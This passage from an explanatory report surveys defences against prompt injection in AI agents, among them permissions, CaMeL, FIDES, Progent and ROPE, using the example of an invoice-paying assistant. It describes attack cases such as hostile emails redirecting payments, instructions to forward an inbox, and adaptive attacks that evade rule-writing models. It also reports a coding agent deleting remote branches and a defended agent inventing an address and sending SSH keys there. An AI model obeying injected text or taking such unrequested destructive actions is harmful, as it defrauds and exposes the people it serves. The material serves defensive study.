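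| Action | Clerk | Assistant | Task | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up this supplier's payment status | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Look up another supplier's prices | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Prepare a payment to this supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Release the payment | Yes | No | No | No |

Most companies already enforce limits on users and programs. Limits on what an agent may do for a particular task are less familiar. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict way to enforce them. An employee signs a sequence of steps before the agent starts. Each step contains a digital fingerprint of the next, which would show if steps had been replaced or reordered. Software releases one step at a time and carries out a tool call only if its arguments meet that step's conditions.

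A hijacked model can still propose a fraudulent payment under this design, but the software rejects any proposal that doesn't fit the signed step. Weng and colleagues report attack success rates close to zero. Their design does not let agents choose tools freely as they work, so it suits routine invoices better than open-ended requests, such as sorting out a supplier's complaint.

### When an agent's rights fall to the sender's

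The limit on the source is the most restrictive of the four. David C of the NCSC quotes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An agent that reads email from strangers should therefore have no privileged tools. David C calls the rule "attractively simple".

Applied strictly, the rule would prevent the invoice assistant from doing most of its job:

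| Task after reading a supplier's email | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| Summarise the invoice for the clerk | Allowed, because it needs no further access |
| Match the invoice to a purchase order | Forbidden, because suppliers can't search the company's records |
| Save a reply in the drafts folder | Forbidden, because suppliers can't write to it |
| Save a note for later sessions | Forbidden, because suppliers can't write to the assistant's memory |
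| Prepare a payment | Forbidden, because suppliers can't add to the payment queue |

The company can recover some of these functions by deciding what suppliers may do. If it has a website where suppliers can submit invoices, the assistant could read a supplier's email and then submit the invoice there on the supplier's behalf. A clerk, or software that hasn't read the email, would then have to match the invoice and prepare the payment. This is less convenient, but it makes the company consider which actions it would let a stranger trigger.

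Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, turn a similar idea into a formal rule. Let X be the set of people whose information influenced a proposed action. Software outside the model then applies this test:

```
Permitted(X) = the actions that every person in X may perform
```

In one example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from a report by Ben. The software allows the update only if both Ava and Ben are permitted to make it, so it doesn't have to detect whether the report contains an attack. If it can't identify who wrote something the agent has read, it blocks the action.

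Adding a person to X can remove permissions but never add any, so the order of work matters. Suppose only Ava may perform one task and only Ben may perform another. An agent that reads documents from both of them at the start can't do either task. It can do both if it completes Ava's task before opening Ben's document, then does Ben's task in a separate branch that hasn't read Ava's document. The invoice assistant is less able to reorder its work this way, because it has to read the invoice to know what to pay.

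Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no action under their rule exceeds the rights of anyone who influenced it. The proof assumes, among other things, that the software has an accurate record of every influence. The invoice assistant's supplier records would often break this assumption. If a clerk copies bank details from a supplier's letter and the software lists only the clerk as the author, X will omit the supplier. The rule also covers kinds of action rather than amounts or recipients, so two people who are both allowed to prepare payments could still influence the agent to pay the wrong account.

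The evidence for Conflux is mostly mathematical. Its tests on the AgentDojo benchmark covered only reading, so they don't show whether it stops harmful actions. Its designers make no claim about how much useful work it allows.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes a less restrictive system called SARA. It permits an agent to use outside text to fill in the details of a task the user has authorised, but not to add a new operation or recipient. If a user asks the agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, the agent may take the file's location from a search result. It may not follow an instruction in the same result to send a copy to someone else. In each of four main evaluations, at most 0.63% of attacks succeeded.

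SARA would let the invoice assistant do more than the Willison–Bista rule would, but it has to interpret text, and its designers accept that it may misinterpret some. It also clears its records at the end of each task. If an email led the assistant to save a false account number in its notes, SARA would have no record of the number's source three weeks later.

### How Progent enforces permissions

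Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place a layer of software between an agent and its tools. The software checks each tool call against a list of rules. In simplified notation, the rules for one invoice might be:

```
allow look_up_supplier when name == "Marlow Paper"
allow prepare_payment when account == "0417" and amount <= 1200
```

A company can't write new rules by hand for every request, so Progent uses a language model to draft them:

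1. Before the agent starts, the model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes the first set of rules. It hasn't yet read any outside text.
2. Ordinary software checks every tool call. It applies rules that forbid calls before rules that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule covers. The agent receives an error message and can try another approach.
3. After a call, the model decides whether the rules might need to change. It sees the call but not the result, so hostile text in that result can't affect this decision.
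4. If a change may be necessary, the model reads the result and proposes new rules.
5. A program called an SMT solver, which checks logical formulas, determines whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones don't.

If A(P) is the set of calls that the old rules allow and A(P′) the set that the new ones allow, the solver checks whether

```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

which means that every call in the new set is also in the old one. If so, the new rules take effect immediately. Otherwise they need approval, which the company can leave to a person or automate.

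Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent carrying out a to-do list in an email. The list asks it to send a summary of recent emails over the messaging service Slack, so the agent needs approval for more tools. Once it learns the user's Slack name, the rules narrow to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this email deceives the model that writes the rules, letting the agent send email would expand its permissions, and the approver can refuse that.

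The team tested Progent on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules. The table gives the attack success rate, meaning the share of test attacks that achieved their goal.

| Arrangement | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First set of rules only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with automatic approval of every expansion | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

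Progent had little effect on how many legitimate tasks the agent completed. It also helped Claude Sonnet 4, which already resisted most attacks, by reducing the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. On ASB, a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9% with GPT-4o. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used a harmful tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one.

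The 1.0% result provides little evidence about the solver, because the researchers approved every expansion it detected. The protection came from the model's ability to write sensible rules. The 0% result does depend on refusing expansions, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never approve unrestricted payments or a malicious address. A busy clerk might approve either, though the clerk would have fewer requests to read because only 6% of updates needed approval.

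The team also tried three attacks aimed at the model that updates the rules, again with automatic approval, and these raised the success rate only marginally. Two of them added a fixed passage to the injected text, and the third used an automated search. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because many defences failed once Nasr and colleagues attacked them persistently.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result could cause Progent to relax its restrictions. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but it offers no protection if the approver accepts the change.

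The solver would also miss some attacks that make the rules narrower. Suppose the clerk's request doesn't include an account number, so the first rules let the assistant prepare a payment to any account. A fraudulent email then causes the model to narrow the rules to allow payments only to the fraudster's account. The new rules allow fewer payments than the old ones, so the software accepts the change without approval.

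A company can prevent this with a fixed Progent rule that forbids payments to any account outside the verified supplier records. People write these fixed rules, and the model can't override them. But Progent can enforce them only on calls that pass through its software. In the version that works with an unmodified agent, the agent's built-in tools can bypass the checks.

### What permissions can't prevent

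Least privilege can't stop an attacker from misusing access that the task needs. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope, and removed two from their AgentDojo tests. In those two, hostile text steered an AI travel agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel information could falsify it instead, and that a person would be deceived too. This is a reasonable limit for a permission system, but the company still bears the loss when its agent makes the wrong choice.

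Progent's tool restrictions stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks, while restricting tools by task barely helped in the Amazon study of task tampering. The results differ because AgentDojo's attackers usually want an action that the user's task doesn't require, such as a payment to a new recipient, whereas task tampering mostly changes a value in the required action. Rules about a tool's arguments can catch some wrong values, but only if the company has a reliable source for the right ones. For instance, a rule can compare an invoice with a purchase order, but not with an agreement made by telephone.

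Permissions that are safe individually can be dangerous together. Suppose an invoice assistant is allowed to update suppliers' contact details and prepare payments. Changing a phone number seems harmless, and preparing payments seems safe because a clerk checks any new bank account by calling the supplier on the number in its record. But if a fraudster first gets the assistant to replace that number with their own, the clerk will call the fraudster, who can confirm the false account.

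An agent can also do harm by using a single permission many times. If a rule lets it make payments of up to $500 without review, it could spend $20,000 in a night by making 40 of them. Progent's rules apply to the arguments of one call at a time, so they can limit each payment but not the total, which would need a daily limit in the payment system itself.

The agencies advise companies to divide work among agents with different roles, such as one that reads and another that acts, and to stop agents from changing their own privileges. Dividing the work keeps any single agent from having some dangerous combinations of permissions. But as the payment-releasing agent shows, the danger returns if the agent that acts accepts whatever the agent that reads sends it.

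Checking for such combinations gets harder as an agent gains tools. An agent with n tools has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check, which is 10 pairs for five tools and 780 for 40, not counting longer sequences. Removing a rarely used tool is often easier than working out everything an attacker could do with it.

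## Keeping untrusted data away from decisions

Permissions limit which actions an agent can take, but a fraudster can still misuse a permitted action, for example by getting the invoice assistant to pay the wrong account. Several research groups have therefore designed agents on the assumption that outside text will sometimes fool a model. Their designs use ordinary software to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions, and some also track where each value came from.

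### Two models instead of one

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant into three parts:

- The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Willison assumes that it could "go rogue at any moment".
- The controller is ordinary software. It runs the tools and stores untrusted text under names such as $VAR1.

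Suppose a clerk asks the invoice assistant to summarise the latest email:

1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and gives the model only that name.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the clerk.

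If an email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, the instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't delete anything. The controller may pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only if it can verify that the answer is harmless, for example because the answer is one of a fixed set of categories.

Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection. The clerk still reads the summary, and an attacker could use it to persuade them to paste confidential information into the attacker's website.

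### CaMeL turns the request into a program

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another flaw in the two-model pattern and presented a system called CaMeL that addresses it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes their example, in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and explains that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps without reading the notes. But the quarantined model has to find the address in them, and hostile text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the plan correctly but sends the document to the attacker.

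CaMeL keeps the two models but adds a way to track and check values:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. This program is the complete plan.
2. Software called an interpreter runs the program. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter has the quarantined model extract it in a specified format, such as an email address.
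3. The interpreter records which earlier values each new value came from. If an address came from an untrusted email, the address is untrusted too.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments against a policy. The policy for sending email might require a trusted recipient. If the recipient is unknown, the system can ask the user.

CaMeL's "capabilities" are tags that record where a value came from and who may read it. They differ from the tickets Hardy wanted for his compiler, which let their holder use a particular object.

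The approach resembles a parameterised query because the system fixes the structure of the task before any untrusted text arrives. Unlike a parameterised query, it also checks the values. The quarantined model can still return the attacker's address, but the interpreter treats that address as untrusted, however convincing the surrounding text is.

The division can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a company could run a small quarantined model on its own computers. The provider of the larger, privileged model would then see the clerk's request but not the emails.

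### Labels for trust and secrecy

CaMeL's tracking is a form of information-flow control, which means labelling data by source and secrecy and having ordinary software block flows that break a policy. The idea is much older than language models. Dorothy Denning described a mathematical version in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* in 1976. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the simplest version for agents, which has two labels for trust and two for secrecy:

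```
trusted ⊑ untrusted
public  ⊑ secret
```

The symbol ⊑ means that data may flow from left to right but not back. For example, a public fact may go into a secret file, but a secret may not go onto a public web page. When software combines two values, the result takes the more restrictive secrecy label and the more restrictive trust label. A draft that combines a trusted secret with an untrusted public remark is therefore both secret and untrusted.

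Companies often need to know exactly who may read something. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a study from Microsoft, describe labels that consist of sets of people. When software combines values x and y, the labels combine as follows:

```
readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
writers(x, y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)
```

When the software combines two values, only people who can read both can read the result, and anyone who could have written either value could have influenced it. Suppose the accounts staff and supplier A can read A's price list, and the accounts staff and supplier B can read B's invoice. Only the accounts staff can read a draft that uses both, so the software won't send it to either supplier.

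Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The trust policy allows an action with real consequences only if both the decision to take it and its arguments are trusted. The secrecy policy allows a message only if everyone who will receive it is allowed to read its contents:

```
recipients ⊆ readers(message)
```

An injected instruction can still trigger a message, but the secrecy policy stops that message from giving information to someone who shouldn't have it.

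The software usually can't determine which parts of a model's input affected its answer, so it gives the answer the combined label of all of that input. After an ordinary agent reads a stranger's email, the trust policy therefore blocks every payment the agent proposes. Keeping untrusted text out of the planning model's conversation avoids this problem.

### Paying a supplier

Suppose a clerk asks the invoice assistant to pay Marlow Paper's latest invoice. The privileged model might write this program:

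```
invoice = latest_invoice("Marlow Paper")
details = quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", invoice)
prepare_payment(supplier = "Marlow Paper",
                amount   = details.amount,
                account  = details.account)
```

The company's policy requires every argument of `prepare_payment` to be trusted. The interpreter would reach these results:

| Argument | Source | Label | Result |
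|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name | The clerk's request | Trusted | Allowed |
| Amount | The invoice | Untrusted | Blocked |
| Account number | The invoice | Untrusted | Blocked |

The policy blocks the account number even if it is correct, because the label shows only where the number came from. A better program would use the verified supplier record:

```
record  = look_up_supplier("Marlow Paper")
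account = record.account
```

Nothing in the invoice can now change the account number, because the program never copies a value from the invoice into that argument. This works only if outsiders can't influence the supplier record.

The amount is harder to protect because the invoice is supposed to supply it. Under a strict policy, the assistant could never prepare a payment from an invoice by itself. The company could add an exception that lets ordinary software mark the amount as trusted if it matches the purchase order. If there is no purchase order, a person would have to approve the amount. Security researchers call marking data as trusted in this way endorsement. The equivalent for secrecy is declassification, or deciding that secret information may be released.

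Labels could also protect against a fraudster who plants a false account number in the assistant's notes, but only if the assistant stores the label with the number. The number will then still be marked as untrusted when the genuine invoice arrives three weeks later.

### How FIDES differs from CaMeL

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, a system that keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time and can respond to some of what it learns. CaMeL instead writes the whole plan before it reads any data.

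1. A tool returns a result with a label on each field. For example, an email's date might be trusted and its text untrusted.
2. FIDES shows the planning model any field that wouldn't make the conversation's label more restrictive. It replaces the others with variable names.
3. The model can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents, or ask a quarantined model to extract something from it.
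4. If necessary, the model can open the variable. The conversation then takes on the variable's label, and the policy may block later actions.

FIDES can also reveal a small amount of information from a text without revealing all of it. It limits the quarantined model to answering yes or no, or choosing from a fixed list. A choice from k options carries at most log₂(k) bits of information, so a choice between "invoice", "reminder", "complaint" and "other" carries at most two bits. A company could accept that much outside influence on some decisions. A hostile email might get the invoice assistant to treat a complaint as an invoice, but it couldn't use this answer to give the planning model a new instruction.

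The guarantee covers only direct flows of data. Suppose the invoice assistant asks a supplier for more time only when the company is short of cash. The request reveals the shortage, even if its text contains no secret. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such indirect flows, because doing so would forbid almost any visible action after the agent has read something secret. CaMeL has the same problem. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working leaks of this kind.

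An agent can reveal secrets by refusing to act. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) asked agents to tidy a shared page that mixed real private records with invented ones. An agent's refusal to delete an entry revealed that the entry was real. On an agent connected to live Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage was 34.7% with an earlier defence and 0% with their system, FlowSeal. FlowSeal labels private records by owner, intercepts every change the agent tries to write or share, and uses a separate model to judge whether the change would disclose a record. It isn't designed to stop prompt injection.

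Companies also need to decide which outputs to check. FIDES normally applies its policies only to tool calls and treats answers shown to the user as harmless. In EchoLeak, however, data left Copilot through an image in an answer. To stop a similar attack, FIDES would need to check answers too, which Costa and colleagues say developers can add.

### Six patterns and what they give up

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to build agents for specific jobs. Each restricts what the agent can do once it has read untrusted text. The researchers, whose employers include IBM and Google, doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current models.

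| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up or still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't use what it finds to decide what to do next |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before reading outside data | Hostile data can still change values, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can still get itself misclassified, and most of its detail is lost |
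| Dual LLM | A quarantined model reads outside text and a privileged model acts | The privileged model can't plan around text it hasn't seen, and extracted values may be false |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that handles the data, as in CaMeL | The program can't adapt to unexpected events, and hostile data can still alter content |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The answer may miss details of the request |

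In one of their examples, which resembles the invoice assistant, a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. An ordinary agent might obey an instruction in one of the files and send other documents to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file could pass as an invoice, but an attacker could achieve the same by supplying an actual invoice.

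Context minimisation protects against malicious instructions in the user's own request. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and include text meant to obtain a large discount. The system turns the request into a database search, then deletes the customer's words before the model presents the results. This would do little to protect the invoice assistant, because the hostile text comes from the mailbox, not from the clerk using the assistant.

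### How much work the agents still complete

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It blocked every injection of the kind it was designed to stop. It also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, so it would cost more to run.

Costa and colleagues also used AgentDojo. The table shows the share of tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them. The policy was the same in the last two columns.

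| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent, with policy | FIDES, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The study emphasises that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policy. But it completed 34 points fewer than an unprotected agent. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under the policy grew to 16 points. With the policy turned off, its system of variables reduced task completion by only 6.3 points. Today's models are much better than GPT-4o or o1, so they would probably make fewer mistakes with the variables, but they still couldn't complete tasks that the policy forbids.

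Without a policy, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Adding a policy reduced both numbers to zero, and FIDES allowed the agent to do more work under that policy.

The count of zero successful attacks depends on how Costa and colleagues counted. After checking the cases by hand, they excluded actions that their policy allowed and attacks that only altered text. They also labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This labelling gave them a clear baseline for comparing designs, but a company can't choose its labels the same way because it doesn't know which fields future attacks will use.

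### When the plan depends on the data

Fixed plans work badly when an agent has to respond to what it finds. Xiang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to fetch sales figures from a billing service that has moved to a new address. An agent with a fixed plan would keep trying the old address instead of looking up the new one and changing its plan. The plan could include alternatives for expected problems, but nobody can list every problem in advance, and an attacker might be able to influence which alternative the agent chooses.

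Ma and colleagues tested this weakness with AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks that require agents to revise their plans. CaMeL completed none of them, even without an attack. Ma and colleagues were promoting their own defence, ROPE, so others should repeat the test, but the result is consistent with CaMeL's design.

FIDES is more flexible, but it can't freely follow instructions in outside text. Costa and colleagues found that 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks required actions that depended on the data, compared with 5% of its office tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says. FIDES blocks most of these, as intended, because an attacker might have written the file.

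Hiding data can also cause errors that an ordinary agent wouldn't make. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, which involved no attacker, a user asked an agent to send SSH keys to Alice, whose address was in the inbox. A defence called PFI hid the address from the planning model, which invented one and sent the keys there.

Wen and colleagues offer a more flexible design called AgentSys. The main agent gives each tool call to a separate worker model, which reads the outside data and returns only values in an agreed format. The main agent can use these values to decide what to do next. AgentSys completed 64.4% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 63.5% for an undefended agent. Attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time against the full system and 2.19% of the time with the isolation alone. The low attack success rates are promising, but a worker can still return a false account number that fits the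 agreed format.

Xiang and colleagues propose letting a model approve changes to the plan, but showing it only a structured description of each change instead of the email or web page that prompted it. They accept that this gives up a complete formal guarantee. In their view, a general-purpose agent should block crude attacks and make sophisticated ones difficult, much as a sensible human assistant would.

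The right compromise depends on the work. Routine invoices follow nearly the same steps every time, so a fixed plan would cause few problems. The response to a supplier's complaint depends on its content, so a clerk may have to choose the next step.

### Writing the policies

A policy can be too strict and too loose at the same time. Xiang and colleagues examine the policy that CaMeL used for sending money in AgentDojo. It requires the recipient to come from the user and to be someone who may see all the payment's details. If a user asks the agent to pay an emailed bill, the policy blocks the payment when the recipient's details appear only in the bill. But the policy doesn't restrict where the amount comes from. If the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers, the agent might look up the price online, where an attacker could plant a higher one, and the policy would allow the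 payment.

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that someone has to write and maintain such policies. Willison is "deeply nervous" about asking users to think about them, because he finds this difficult himself after two decades of working on application security. Asking the user about every uncertain case isn't a good alternative, because people who see constant requests start approving them automatically.

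ROPE reduces this work by adapting the rules to each request:

1. During setup, the company lists the tools that can change something and the arguments that could cause harm. Each of these arguments gets a default rule about where its value may come from.
2. When a user makes a request, a model adjusts the rules. It reads the request and trusted account information, but no outside text.
3. Before each sensitive tool call, ordinary software checks that the protected values appear in an accepted source. This can be the request, an authenticated source that the user named, or the user's own protected records.

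With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, an agent using ROPE completed 36.7% of tasks, compared with 46.7% for an undefended agent. Attacks on the ROPE agent succeeded 0.3% of the time. But ROPE checks only that a value appears in an accepted source, not that the agent uses it correctly. A hostile email could still make the invoice assistant pay the wrong supplier if both suppliers' accounts were in the protected records.

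A company automating one narrow process has an easier job than the designers of a general assistant. It can write a few fixed rules for `prepare_payment` and test them on last year's invoices to see how many genuine payments they would have blocked.

### Deciding what counts as trusted

Narisetty and colleagues argue that none of the systems they examined has detailed enough rules for assigning the first labels. Most treat the user's request as trusted, but a clerk might paste a paragraph from a supplier's email into it. If an attacker wrote that paragraph, it would carry the clerk's authority, because the software would be working as designed but with the wrong labels.

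If a company marks its whole supplier database as trusted, an old fraudulent entry will pass every check. The company could instead trust only account numbers that someone has confirmed by telephone, and record who confirmed them. An email with a valid signature isn't a safe substitute for the call, because a criminal may have broken into the supplier's email account.

Costa and colleagues suggest that a company could run a document through an injection filter and mark it as trusted if it passes, but they warn that relying on such detectors weakens the guarantee. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on filters illustrate the risk, because an attacker who gets one document past the filter would have it treated as trusted everywhere. It is safer to keep the document's untrusted label and endorse only individual values that ordinary software or a person has verified.

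### False content in permitted fields

Untrusted text can do harm without changing the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that sends the day's schedule to the user's boss. Hostile text in the calendar can't change the recipient or add another email, but it can change what the boss reads. Similarly, Costa and colleagues note that an email could make a quarantined model return an empty summary.

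CaMeL's threat model explicitly excludes attacks that only change text. This limit is reasonable for a system that protects actions, but people also act on text. If the invoice assistant wrongly summarises a complaint as resolved, the clerk may ignore it and lose the supplier.

A stricter policy could require the content itself to be trusted, but the assistant could then do very little with outside mail. If the company has its own record, software can check the content against it, as with the invoice and the purchase order. Otherwise, the assistant can at least show the clerk which statements came from outside and link to the original email, though this doesn't establish whether the statements are true.

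### Tests against attackers who adapt

Most of the evidence for these designs comes from fixed sets of attacks, the kind of test that made filters look stronger than they were. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published a small adaptive test of one defence outside the model, Progent, which checks tool calls against permission rules. They did not test CaMeL or FIDES.

The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that the researchers ran themselves. They took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and repeated the whole study three times. Their adaptive attack targeted the model that updates Progent's rules.

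| Condition | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% |

Progent withstood this attack, but the attack may have been weak. The researchers think the changes meant to deceive the rule-writing model also made the injected text less persuasive to the agent. In one of the three settings, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so only the other two are useful for comparison. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many calls to the model.

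Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools around this approach, and their study hasn't been peer reviewed. They describe the result as consistent with the idea that software checks are harder to beat than filters, but not as proof.

Ma and colleagues used a stronger adaptive attack, in which a model rewrote the injected text over six rounds. On AgentDyn, it succeeded more than 12% of the time against Progent with two of the agent models. Against DRIFT, a defence that uses a model to judge changes to the plan, the attack success rate with one agent model rose from 7.1% to 28.5%. The attack had almost no effect on ROPE. These results support keeping models out of the final check, although they again come from ROPE's own designers.

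They also prove that rewording untrusted text can't change ROPE's decision about a given value if the labels are correct, though it can still change which tool calls the agent attempts. An attacker would therefore have to cause harm through values the policy accepts, arguments it doesn't restrict, or a mistake in the labels. Ma and colleagues didn't run the adaptive attack on CaMeL because CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, and they didn't test FIDES. So neither study shows how the two best-known designs would perform against a determined attacker.

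### Use in products

It is unclear whether any major product relies on these designs. Google DeepMind developed CaMeL and Microsoft developed FIDES, and both companies sell AI assistants, but the published results for both systems come from simulated tasks. Developers can try FIDES using code and a tutorial from Microsoft, but their release doesn't show that Copilot uses it. Narisetty and colleagues mention a "deployed form" of FIDES, in which data with a missing label counts as trusted, but they don't connect it to a particular product.

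Adopting either design takes considerable work. Narisetty and colleagues note that developers would have to rewrite an agent to use CaMeL or replace its planner to use FIDES, whereas they can add Progent to an existing agent. A company buying an assistant can ask the vendor whether the model that chooses tool calls also reads the full text of incoming emails. If it does, the assistant doesn't separate untrusted data from decisions, even if a second model screens the mail.

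## Human approval, isolation and recovery

An agent that keeps untrusted text away from its decisions will still propose some wrong actions, because a permitted value can be false or the model can misunderstand the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's incident log in which its coding agent, Claude Code, misinterpreted an instruction and deleted code branches from a remote repository, with no attacker involved. A company can guard against such errors by having a person approve actions first, limiting what the agent can reach, and making its actions reversible.

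### What makes approval a real check

Human approval means that software holds an action proposed by an agent until a person allows it. This is a real check only if the person:

- sees the true effect of the action
- has information that doesn't come from the agent or from whatever may have misled it
- has time to use that information
- can refuse without halting the rest of the work

Suppose a supplier's email gives a new account number and the invoice assistant puts it on a payment. The company could ask the clerk to click a confirmation button or to telephone the supplier.

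| What the clerk needs | Button labelled "Confirm payment to Marlow Paper" | Call to a number already on file |
|---|---|---|
| The true effect | The label doesn't mention that the account has changed | The clerk knows which account number is in question |
| Independent information | Everything on the screen comes from the assistant | The supplier states its own account number |
| Time | The clerk has a queue of similar requests | The payment waits until someone has made the call |
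| A way to refuse | Refusing may hold up the whole batch | The company holds one payment and releases the others |

The approval screen would help more if the host built it from the tool call and showed the old and new account numbers side by side, instead of displaying the agent's description of the payment. The clerk would then notice the change, but would still need the phone call to find out whether it was genuine.

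The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. If the invoice assistant could decide for itself, an email that led it to change an account number could also lead it to classify the change as routine and skip approval. The agencies recommend classifying actions in advance by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

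### Trust prompts in coding tools

Programmers often open projects written by strangers, and coding agents ask them first whether they trust the project. The answer matters because a project can include settings that start other programs with the programmer's own access to the computer. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) describes how the security firm Adversa AI compared these prompts. All four tools made "yes" the default answer, but they differed in what they told the programmer:

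| Tool | What the prompt said about programs the project could start |
|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Listed them by name |
| Cursor CLI | Mentioned MCP in general terms |
| Copilot CLI | Nothing |
| Claude Code | Nothing specific; it asked, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" |

An earlier version of Claude Code's prompt warned that the project could run code through MCP and let the programmer trust the folder with MCP turned off. Anthropic removed both. When Claude Code ran on an automated build server, no prompt appeared, because nobody was there to answer it.

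In October 2026, another security company, Forever Security, published flaws in the browsers built into five coding assistants. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, Anthropic and Microsoft declined the company's reports, both citing Workspace Trust, the prompt that asks a developer to trust a project folder. Microsoft's VS Code still had no fix on 29 October, and a malicious project could expose a developer's passwords and keys.

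The vendors are right that running a stranger's code has always been risky and that no tool can fully protect someone who chooses to do it. But a developer who clicks "Trust" may only want help reading the project, and may not know that the click also covers files elsewhere on the computer. Gal Weizman of Forever Security argues that the tools are unusable without that click, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". A prompt like this records consent and may shift responsibility to the user, but it doesn't give the user the information to decide or a practical way to refuse.

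The invoice assistant could have the same flaw. If the setup screen asks the clerk to trust the accounts mailbox, a single click in January would approve every email that strangers send to it for the rest of the year.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them, which security specialists call approval fatigue. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high acceptance rates don't prove that users were careless.

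Anthropic also tested attention directly in an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

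The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own systems, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing these prompts with an automated check. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Among active command-line users, 48% had created a standing rule that allowed any or nearly any command. A company may therefore believe that its programmers review each action when many of them have bypassed the prompts.

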